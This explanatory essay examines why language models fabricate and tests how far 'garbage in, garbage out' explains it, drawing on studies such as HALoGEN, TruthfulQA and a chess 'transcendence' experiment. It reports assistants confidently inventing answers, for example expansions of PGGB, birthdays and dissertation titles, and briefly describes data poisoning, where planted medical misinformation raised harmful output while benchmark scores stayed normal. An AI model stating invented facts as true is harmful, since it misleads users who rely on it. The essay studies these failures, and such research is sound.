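# Why language models fabricate, and how far "garbage in, garbage out" explains it

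## How a language model produces text, and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They rarely get the capital of a country wrong, but on less familiar topics they sometimes make, just as fluently, a specific statement that is false and that no source ever contained. Researchers usually call this hallucination; a plainer word is fabrication. People often explain it by saying that the model must have learned from bad data, on the old computing principle of "garbage in, garbage out".

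Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On 11 November 2025 they asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters have several meanings and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

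All three are wrong. In genomics the letters stand for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program that builds one graph from many genomes so that biologists can see where they differ. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) and *A pangenome graph reference of 30 chicken genomes* both spell out the name, so the right answer was in print before the test. Another field may use the letters differently, but then a sensible reply would have been to ask which field the question came from. The three wrong answers also have nothing in common. If a popular but mistaken web page had taught the models a false expansion, at least two of them would probably have agreed. This is weak evidence, since the companies train on different collections of text, but it is a first reason to doubt that bad data explains the case.

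### From training text to printed answer

A model does not handle text as letters or sentences. It handles tokens, which are words or pieces of words: a common word is often a single token, while a rare string like "PGGB" may break into several. (Kalai and colleagues note that this makes models poor at counting letters. It may also have something to do with Claude's answer, whose initials do not spell PGGB at all.) Given any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

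p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the token w₂ given that w₁ came before it.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that start out arbitrary. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets them. The training program takes a passage from a huge body of text, has the model compute a probability for the token that actually comes next, and calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that penalty, and repeats the process with more text.

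Suppose the training text includes a genomics article containing the words "PanGenome Graph Builder (PGGB)". Training on that sentence pushes the model's parameters slightly towards the right expansion. But the text also includes a vast number of sentences that expand other abbreviations, and each one pushes the parameters towards the general pattern that "stands for" is followed by a short run of capitalised words, usually with matching initials. The pattern therefore gets much more support than the expansion of PGGB, which appears in only a few sentences. Pretraining also supplies examples of fluent language without labelling them true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out.

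Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes the usual order as training on large collections of text, then fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow users' instructions. This later training, or post-training, uses example answers, people's preferences between competing answers, and scored tasks. It can make a model much less prone to fabricate, but it does so by changing the same parameters and adds no store of records.

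When a user types the question, the model receives it as part of a prompt, which also includes any earlier conversation and any instructions or documents the developer has added. The model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token. Suppose the answer so far is "PGGB stands for", and "Polynomial" now has a probability of 6%, "Perfect" 5% and "PanGenome" 4%, with the rest spread thinly over hundreds of other words. (These numbers are invented, and the example counts each word as one token.) Decoding picks "Polynomial". A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable token. The chosen word is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. "Gaussian" is now a plausible continuation, since the two words often appear together in mathematical writing, and "Graph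 Builder" has become improbable. Two more picks complete the expansion. Each pick was reasonable given the words before it. The user sees the finished phrase but not the probabilities, and so can't tell that its first word had a probability of only 6%.

An answer beginning "I don't know" is another possible continuation, and whether the model produces it depends on how likely training has made such replies to similar questions.

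The program does not look up facts at any point in this sequence. The model contains no list of abbreviations for it to consult, and it never compares the finished phrase with a record. Kalai and colleagues contrast a neural network with a database of publication titles, which would be a more reliable source for a reference. The program produces correct answers the same way it produces false ones. "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" because an enormous amount of text has made that continuation overwhelmingly likely.

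The exception is an assistant with a search tool. A separate program fetches documents and places them in the prompt, which is called retrieval. With a genomics page in the prompt, "PanGenome" would probably become by far the most likely first word. The model still writes its answer token by token, using probabilities that the page has shifted, rather than simply copying out the relevant line.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

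A fabrication is a plausible, specific statement that is false or unsupported and that the model did not copy from a source. The word does not imply intent to deceive. The three expansions of PGGB are fabrications. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives another example, in which a model asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, describes its unique collection of novels.

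A copied error is a false statement that a model repeats because its training data or its prompt contained it. If thousands of web pages carry the same misconception and the model repeats it, the prediction has worked as designed and the fault lies in the text. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish such errors from answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), depending only on the random numbers used in decoding. An error copied from widespread false text, by contrast, tends to be the same each time.

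Telling the two apart with certainty requires searching the training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did this in *HALoGEN* for several kinds of false statement and sorted them into three types. In Type A, the correct fact was in the training text and the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the training text contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context. In Type C, the text contained neither the correct fact nor the false one. Types A and C are fabrications, provided the false statement was nowhere in the text. Type B includes copied errors, but also less clear cases, such as some found in computer code. When asked to write programs, models sometimes import software packages that do not exist in the public index. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of these invented names occurred somewhere in a large body of web text. Ravichander and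 colleagues read a sample of the matching documents and found names that were correct in their original context: a module inside somebody's own project, a package since withdrawn, a function belonging to some other package. The model had copied the names, but no source had claimed that anyone could install them. These cases are borderline, and it would be a stretch to call them bad data.

Searching a model's training data is also often impossible in practice. Of the models in the code study, only OLMo had public training data, so Ravichander and colleagues had to search public collections as stand-ins for the rest. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell whether the model copied it.

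Three other things resemble fabrication but have different causes. One is the outdated answer. In another example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although the Paris games have since taken place. They do not count this as hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) does count statements that were once accurate and no longer are. Bang and colleagues' definition is more useful for tracing where false statements come from, because it separates fabrication from cases where the model faithfully reproduced text that was correct when it was written.

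Reasoning errors are a separate category. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. The question contained everything needed for the right answer (30), so the error was not caused by a missing or false fact.

An invented sentence counts as fabrication when the reader has reason to take it as a claim about the world. Someone who asks for a story about an imaginary bookshop wants invention. Alansari and Luqman admit a grey zone here, since people doing creative work may value output that would be a fault elsewhere, and Ravichander and colleagues leave creative tasks out of their tests.

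### False of the world, or false to the text

Whether a statement counts as false depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this an error because it departs from the supplied text, while one who works on general questions would call it true. In a starker example from Bang and colleagues, the supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris.

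The two standards have separate histories. Researchers on machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and those working on summaries used it for anything the original document did not support, even if it was correct. The term came to cover factual errors in general only as people began asking models questions without supplying a document. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify its reference world (what counts as true), what part of it the model can observe, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The reference is the real world when a model answers a question without a document, but it is the article when a model summarizes one. A summary claiming that a company beat earnings expectations is therefore false if the article reports that it missed them, whatever the company's real accounts show.

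*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on this scheme, tests a dozen models in artificial environments whose true state is fully known. The best models made almost no mistakes about what they could observe directly, but they still erred when they had to rely on memory or work out the consequences of an event. The definition of fabrication needs the word "unsupported" to cover tasks with a supplied text. If a model adds a true detail to a summary that wasn't in the original document, a reader who trusts the summary will wrongly believe the document contained it.

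### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that the word appealed to language researchers because hallucinated text seems grounded in something real, just as a hallucination seems real to the person who has it. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing, so the metaphor hints at senses or even consciousness, and that it uses a symptom of mental illness carelessly. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap without intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues for this term, partly out of worry that "fabrication" suggests malice. But *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions in the literature, notes that "confabulation" also has psychiatric associations and lists "fact fabrication" among the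 viable replacements.

Researchers also define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from one run to the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for cases where the model gets a question wrong, with no sign of doubt, under every rephrasing and setting they try.

### Abstention and calibration

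OpenAI divides responses to questions with one right answer into correct answers, errors and abstentions, in which the model gives a reply such as "I don't know" instead of guessing. It considers an error worse than an abstention. Published research often does not keep these outcomes separate. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that expressed uncertainty should be treated separately from hallucination, but only four reported separating the two in their own work.

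To abstain at the right moments, a system needs a trustworthy measure of how likely it is to be right. The standard for trustworthiness here is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues explain with the statistician A. P. Dawid's analogy of a weather forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, about 30% of the claims to which a calibrated language model gives a probability of 30% should be true, whether that probability is expressed in words or implied by the model's token probabilities. The proofs of Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker condition than full calibration.

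A perfectly calibrated model can still know little and make false statements. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answered wrongly, and attached a confidence of 0% to each answer, would have no calibration error. In a less extreme case, closer to PGGB, a model spreads its probability evenly over ten expansions, one of which is right. Its 10% figures are calibrated, but if decoding picks one expansion and the assistant prints it as fact, the user gets a false answer nine times out of ten.

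## What "garbage in, garbage out" claims

The idea behind the phrase is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, recalled that members of Parliament had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put the wrong figures into the machine. He wrote that he could not understand "the kind of confusion of ideas" that would lead anyone to ask this. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* retells the exchange and traces the phrase itself to a newspaper article of 10 November 1957 about US Army computing.

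Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints that article, from *The Hammond Times* of Indiana. In it William Mellin, a soldier who programmed computers for the Signal Corps, explains that a sloppily programmed problem gives an incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself" and so can't correct the programmer's mistakes. At least five books instead credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use the 305 RAMAC computer. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he believed he had coined it in 1958 or 1959, but then asked, "Did I?" The newspaper article is earlier, and Mellin did not claim the phrase either, so nobody knows who coined it. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase was modelled on the accounting terms LIFO and FIFO ("last in, first out" and "first in, first out").

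In a 1961 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, W. E. Patton complained that data-processing staff used "garbage in, garbage out" to defend themselves when a system gave bad results. He thought a proper system needed controls on the processing and the output as well as the input.

### A saying made for fixed rules

Mellin and Fuechsel worked with programs that apply fixed rules to the figures they receive. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by an hourly rate, so if a clerk types 400 hours instead of 40, the pay comes out ten times too high. If the hours and the rate are right, the pay is right too, provided that the programmer wrote the rule correctly and the machine is working. Mellin's "garbage" included mistakes in the program, so the saying also holds in reverse. Anyone who finds a wrong payslip can trace the error back to the figures or the program.

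With a language model, by contrast, no programmer wrote the rule for getting from "PGGB stands for" to an expansion. Training derived the model's parameters from a large body of text, and the model applies them to questions that text may never have answered. If the payroll file has no entry for an employee, the program prints an error message or nothing, whereas a language model still produces some continuation when its training text lacks the answer. We can therefore safely infer wrong input from a wrong payslip, but inferring it from a chatbot's wrong answer needs a separate argument.

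### Two claims and their logic

Taken literally, "garbage in, garbage out" means that if the input is bad, the output will be bad. People who use it to explain a chatbot's mistake usually rely on the converse, that if the output is bad, the input must have been bad. Neither follows from the other. Rain makes the street wet, but a street may also be wet because someone has washed a car.

There are four possible combinations of input and output, and each claim excludes exactly one of them.

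| | True output | False output |
|---|---|---|
| Sound input | Compatible with both claims | Excluded by the converse claim |
| Bad input | Excluded by the forward claim | Compatible with both claims |

The converse claim, that bad output means bad input, has a more hopeful wording, that good input gives good output. The two wordings are contrapositives, so they are true or false together. Both rule out false output from sound input, and a single case of it refutes them both. Such a case doesn't refute the forward claim that bad input gives bad output.

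People use both wordings. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students why language models hallucinate. Most of those who answered blamed how the models generate text, but twenty comments blamed the training data. One student wrote that people keep repeating the wrong thing until ChatGPT starts to believe it. Shoufan and Esmaeil also argue that students who picture the model as a kind of search engine may wrongly assume that hallucination would disappear if the training data were complete.

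A more cautious version of the claim is that most false statements by language models come from bad data. This is a statistical claim, so a single counterexample does not refute it, just as one lung cancer patient who never smoked does not refute the claim that smoking causes most lung cancer. Surveys of the field tend to take a similar position. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls defects in training data a primary driver of hallucination. Lamba and colleagues write that data quality largely affects a model's accuracy, but they list the model's design and the way it generates text as further causes.

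Testing the statistical claim requires counting copied errors as well as fabrications, because copying is the most obvious way false text produces false answers. The count also depends on what qualifies as bad data, a term that often means different things in the surveys and in criticism of them.

### Four inputs and four faults

A payroll program has one obvious input, but a language model has up to four. Pretraining text and post-training examples change the model's parameters. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* (Treder, Lee and Tsvetanov, 2024) explains that the parameters then stay fixed, and that the prompt and any retrieved documents influence the answer without changing them. A false sentence in the pretraining text can therefore affect every user, although it is one among billions, while one in a prompt affects only that conversation but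 may affect it strongly. *Data Security in Large Language Models* cites the example of clinical case descriptions into which someone has slipped a false medical detail, which models may then elaborate on with high confidence.

Any of these inputs can be faulty in several ways. Suppose a user asks who runs the library in a small town. The training text may contain a false answer, because a web page names somebody who never worked there. The correct answer may be missing, because no page names the librarian, or rare, because only one issue of a local newsletter does. Or the text may be outdated, because many pages name the previous librarian and were correct when written.

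Alansari and Luqman count all four among the data-related causes of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds conflicting information, which usually means that one of the sources is false or outdated. It also lists exposure bias as a data failure. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when a model continues text from its training data, and use, when it has to continue its own output. Correcting the training text would not remove that mismatch, so "data failure" is a very broad category here.

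Only the false web page corresponds to Babbage's wrong figures. But people used "garbage" broadly before they applied it to language models. The *GIGO* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, records that people also apply the phrase to human decisions based on "faulty, incomplete, or imprecise data".

### A dilemma about "garbage"

If "garbage" means false statements, the converse claim is testable, because a false answer from a model whose inputs contained no falsehoods would refute it. Kalai and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write that hallucination is "not purely garbage-in garbage-out". They accept that falsehoods in the training data can cause hallucination, but argue that errors would occur even if every training sentence were true.

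If "garbage" also covers missing and rare facts, the claim becomes very hard to refute, because no finite collection of text states every fact, let alone states every fact often. Every collection is then garbage, and "bad output shows bad input" is true before anyone has looked at any output. The claim also no longer explains anything. Three assistants failed to learn the meaning of PGGB from their training text but learned the capital of France from the same text, so "the data were bad" is as true of their right answers as of their wrong ones. The forward claim, which most people find obvious, becomes false, because models trained on garbage in this sense often answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues mention an ideal exception, a perfect predictor trained on an infinite amount of error-free text, which would generate no falsehoods, but no developer will ever have such text.

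A defender of the broad sense can make a stronger case by judging the data one question at a time. On this version, a false answer shows that the training text lacked, or barely contained, the fact the question called for. This claim is substantive and reasonable, and models make more mistakes about facts that seldom appear in their training text. But *HALoGEN* searched training data and found false answers even where the text contained the correct fact. A defender could reply that the fact may have been rare in those cases.

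However, it is odd to count rarity as a flaw in data. An obituary that appears once is good input for a database, which stores a date as reliably after one entry as after a thousand. It is poor input only for a system that needs repetition to learn, and calling it garbage blames the text for that system's limitation.

A missing fact explains why a model could not give the right answer, but not why it gave a wrong one instead of saying "I don't know". A library catalogue also lacks many books, but a search for one of them returns no result rather than an invented entry.

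### The replacement test

The narrow sense of "garbage" suggests a test. Suppose we replaced every false statement in a model's training data with a true one about the same matter and changed nothing else, including the amount of text, how often each subject comes up, the model's design and the training procedure. We would then retrain the model and ask it a question it had answered falsely before. If the false answer went away, false training data caused it, but if the model still fabricated an answer, it did not need false data to do so.

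Nobody can do this with the text of the whole web, so for a commercial model it remains a thought experiment. Researchers can get close by writing a small training text in which they know every sentence is true, or by assuming error-free text in a mathematical proof, as Kalai and colleagues do.

Training and decoding both involve chance, so the test has to compare error rates over many attempts. If correcting the training text led Claude to invent a different expansion of PGGB, that would not count as a fix. The test also slightly favors the bad-data explanation, because replacing a wrong birthday on a web page with the right one may add a fact that the text previously lacked.

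The replacement test leaves missing facts missing, so it can detect only one of the four faults. This is deliberate, because falsehood and ignorance call for different remedies. Adding facts would cure many fabrications. A model would presumably get an obscure birthday right if its training text mentioned the date hundreds of times. But that would not show that the original text was bad, just as giving students the answers before an exam would stop them guessing without proving that their textbook contained mistakes.

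The same test works for the other inputs. It is easy to run on a prompt or a retrieved document, because one only has to correct the text and ask again.

### Six cases

The following cases differ in what, if anything, the replacement would change.

- A repeated myth. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model repeats it. OpenAI uses "garbage in, garbage out" for errors of this kind, with conspiracy theories as the example.
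- An invented birthday. The researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn.
- A miscounted letter. When they asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. There is one, and the question itself contains the evidence.
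- An invented reference. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them had the right title or the right year.
- A summary that contradicts its source. In the earnings example, the summary turns a missed forecast into a beaten one. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts the source content. The article is accurate, so the prompt contains nothing to replace.
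- An answer to a question with a false premise. The question about Storyhouse, the nonexistent bookshop, was of this kind. Here the falsehood is in the prompt, and correcting it would remove the question.

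## When false training data produces false output, and when it does not

The claim that bad input gives bad output best fits repeated myths, such as the one about the Great Wall. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and finance. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help.

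The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates how often the model answered correctly, because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, while 42% were informative but false.

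Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones of the same design. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the version with 175 billion answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. If the models gave false answers because they had learned too little, larger models should do better. Lin and colleagues expect that trend for mistakes such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). But a larger model also predicts its training text more accurately, so it is more likely to repeat a false answer that people often write.

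Lin and colleagues tried out more than half of the questions on GPT-3 first and discarded those it consistently got right, which partly explains the low scores. Odd wording could also have caused some of the errors. But larger models did better than smaller ones when one to three words were changed to turn each question into ordinary trivia. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to select questions, also got less truthful with size. So the errors probably came from misconceptions rather than the wording, although Lin and colleagues did not search the training text for those misconceptions. The 58% also does not show how often GPT-3 made false statements in ordinary use.

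Some of the false answers don't come from anyone's false claim. GPT-3 generated the claim that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, and a recommendation to use a stake against vampires. A novelist isn't making a false claim, and someone writing about the mirror superstition may correctly say that people believe it. The model repeats the content without the context that marked it as fiction or folklore. The replacement test, which swaps false statements in the training text for true ones, would leave the novels unchanged.

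### A small amount of false text

False text can do damage even when it is much rarer than a popular myth. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites a study of data poisoning, the deliberate insertion of false or harmful material into training data. The study found that small amounts of medical misinformation could increase a model's harmful output, and that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. This tests the forward claim more directly than *TruthfulQA* does, because the experimenters control the training data.

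A small number of false sentences could distort a model's answers on a subject that little else in its training text covers. Suppose somebody adds 200 false sentences about a rarely used drug to a training text of a billion sentences. They are a negligible share of the whole, but if only 50 other sentences discuss that drug, the false ones make up 80% of the text about it. Answers about other drugs would be unaffected, which may be why a general medical exam fails to reveal the problem. For a given question, then, the overall quality of the training text matters less than the balance of true and false statements about that subject.

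### Examples that say more than their source

Training examples can also teach a model to add unsupported detail even when every sentence in them is true. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize news, using articles paired with editors' summaries. One article reports that a company has a new chief executive. The editor knows that she is 52 and includes her age in the summary, although the article doesn't mention it.

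During training, the model has to give a probability to "52" at that point in the summary. Nothing in the article helps. Unless the model already knows her age from elsewhere, all it can do to reduce the penalty is to spread its probability over plausible ages for a chief executive. After many such pairs, it will tend to put an age in that position whether or not the article gives one. A fact-checker could go through all the summaries and find nothing to correct, because the fault is in the pairing of summary and article. In the narrow sense of "garbage", these data are clean. (Fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts raises a similar problem.)

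Ravichander and colleagues read 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better models in their tests. In 83, the model had garbled something in the article, and in 17 it had added something from outside. Eleven of those 17 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. In a further sample of 50 errors by OLMo, 46% were additions from outside, often a date or other detail of time. They looked for support in a sample of OLMo's training documents and found none. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to add details of a certain kind, but they did not test that explanation. Training examples whose summaries don't match their articles could explain at most a minority of the better models' errors.

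### A fact stated 100 times

Whether false statements in the training text produce false answers depends on how common they are relative to true ones and on how the model picks words. "Garbage in, garbage out" therefore doesn't always hold if read strictly.

Suppose 100 web pages give the birth year of a minor painter. Eighty say 1871, which is right, and twenty say 1817, because somebody swapped two digits and others copied the mistake. Let q be the probability that the model gives to 1871, with the rest going to 1817. The average training penalty over the 100 pages is

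L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 if q is 0.5, to 0.50 if q is 0.8, and to 0.93 if q is 0.99. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.8, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in its data. Raising q further would add more loss on the twenty pages that give 1817 than it would remove on the pages that give 1871.

If the program samples, choosing each year with the probability it has assigned to that year, its answer is wrong 20% of the time. The forward claim then holds exactly, because a fifth of the text is false and so are a fifth of the answers. If the program always chooses the most likely year, its answer is never wrong, and the twenty false pages don't affect it.

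If the proportions are reversed, so that eighty pages give the wrong year, 1817, sampling produces a wrong answer 80% of the time. Always choosing the most likely year produces a wrong answer every time, so the output is wrong more often than the data. Lin and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely word, so a misconception that people write more often than its correction would tend to appear every time.

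In a third version, only forty pages give the right year, and the other sixty each give a different wrong one. Sampling is now wrong 60% of the time. But each wrong year appears on only one page, so 1871 is still the most likely answer and the second program is still always right. False text does the most harm when many pages repeat the same error.

A real model only approximates these figures. The pages will use different words, so a question phrased like one of them may lead the model to give that page's answer.

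### Models that do better than their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this reasoning into a proof and tested it on chess. They use "transcendence" for a model that performs better than the best of the people who produced its training data, whom they call experts, however weak they are. In their idealized setting, k experts supply the answers, with one picked at random for each question, and the model learns from unlimited data. The predictor with the lowest training penalty is then the average of the experts:

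f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x))

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that samples from this average will score the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. A model that always gives the most likely answer (or samples at a temperature close to zero) in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, which can score higher than any single expert.

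For example, suppose three people answer questions in history, law and medicine. Each knows a different subject perfectly and guesses among ten answers in the other two. If the questions are evenly divided among the subjects, each person gets 40% right, so 60% of the answers are false. On any question, the right answer has a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, and each of the nine wrong answers has just under 7%. A model trained to match these probabilities is wrong 60% of the time if it samples its answers, but never wrong if it always picks the most likely one.

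For the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the text of game records from Lichess, a public chess server, without access to the board or the rules. They limited one model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, another's to 1300 and a third's to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. At ordinary temperatures, they did not surpass those players.

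The third model never surpassed the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make many different mistakes, which cancel out, whereas players rated around 1500 tend to make the same ones. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data sets from stronger players. With only three models, this remains a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the painter example, in which the sixty wrong years were all different.

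The chess result concerns bad moves rather than false statements. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved existing language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That finding is closer to the subject but provides little evidence about false training data. Zhang and colleagues add that the effect only removes errors, and is no evidence that a model can find solutions its human sources could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to factual knowledge, using simulated experts who write from parts of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Several kinds of diversity in the data again helped a model outperform its sources.

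### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Diversity matters because scattered errors compete with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this more directly by training small models on worked mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

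Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when trained on data with random errors and 49% when the errors followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the 49% score being below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the models wrote solutions to 500 test problems, choosing the most likely symbol at each step, those trained with random errors got 53% right and those trained with the false rule got 36% right.

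The proportion of false solutions also mattered. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 90% of pairs, much as in the reversed painter example. When the errors were random and outnumbered the correct solution four to one, the model still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, whereas a model that only matched frequencies would have given it 20%.

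Krestnikov repeated the consistent condition with Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half the text. The models did not prefer the original paragraphs.

The advantage of truth over random error is smaller than it first appeared. The usual method compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and by that method the correct solution won 87% of the time. But a model that splits its probability equally between right and wrong, with the wrong half divided among ten answers, will still favour the right answer over each wrong one. For this reason, Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper, including the claim that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. In one unexplained exception, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, and the correct solution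 kept a small lead. The models were small and the problems mostly artificial, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to commercial systems. The contrast between scattered and consistent errors is more likely to carry over, since it also follows from the arithmetic.

Typing errors and misremembered dates differ from page to page, but thousands of people repeat a myth in the same way. This helps to explain why misconceptions survive in the training text of a large model.

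### What later training does to a copied misconception

Post-training can suppress misconceptions a base model has picked up. Lin and colleagues report that several models released soon after their test did better than the original GPT-3 but still fell far short of the human score. These included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results show that later training can help but don't measure how often a current assistant repeats a myth.

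A model can give fewer false answers without giving more true ones. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often it avoided falsehoods, but not on how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompt seems to have made its answers more evasive but no better informed. Further training can do more because it can supply corrections. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. When it then judged answers from models it had not seen, it agreed with human judges at least 90% of the time. But the labelled answers covered the test's own questions, so the model had partly learned the correct answers, and the result does not show that it could spot myths in general.

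It is less clear whether the original text still matters after such training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The more 4chan text a base model was trained on, the more toxic its output was, as the forward claim predicts.

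They then applied a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. After this treatment, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text grew too large. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can remove it with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, a simple classifier detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the models trained with 4chan.

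So the same bad data made the base model worse and the finished system better. Li and colleagues measured toxicity, not truth, so their result doesn't show that training on myths helps a model avoid them. An insult is often recognizable from its wording, but a false claim about heart attacks looks like a true one. They also cite earlier findings that later training tends to bypass the mechanism behind toxic output rather than remove it. If the same is true of misconceptions, a model that has stopped repeating a myth may still repeat it when given an unusual prompt. Post-training can also add bad data of its own, because raters who believe a myth will reward the model for repeating it.

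### How much false output comes from false data

No one appears to have measured what share of all false statements by language models comes from false training data. The searches by Ravichander and colleagues come closest, and their results vary widely by task.

The figures are highest for invented software packages, but they come from small samples (28 of 73 names for OLMo, 21 of 29 for one of the Llama models), and many of the names were correct where they originally appeared. The figures are low for meetings that could not have happened. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to describe famous encounters between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. For three models, they took 100 of the invented meetings and checked whether the two names ever appeared in the same training document. They rarely found such a document, even though they generously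 counted any that contained both names as a possible source.

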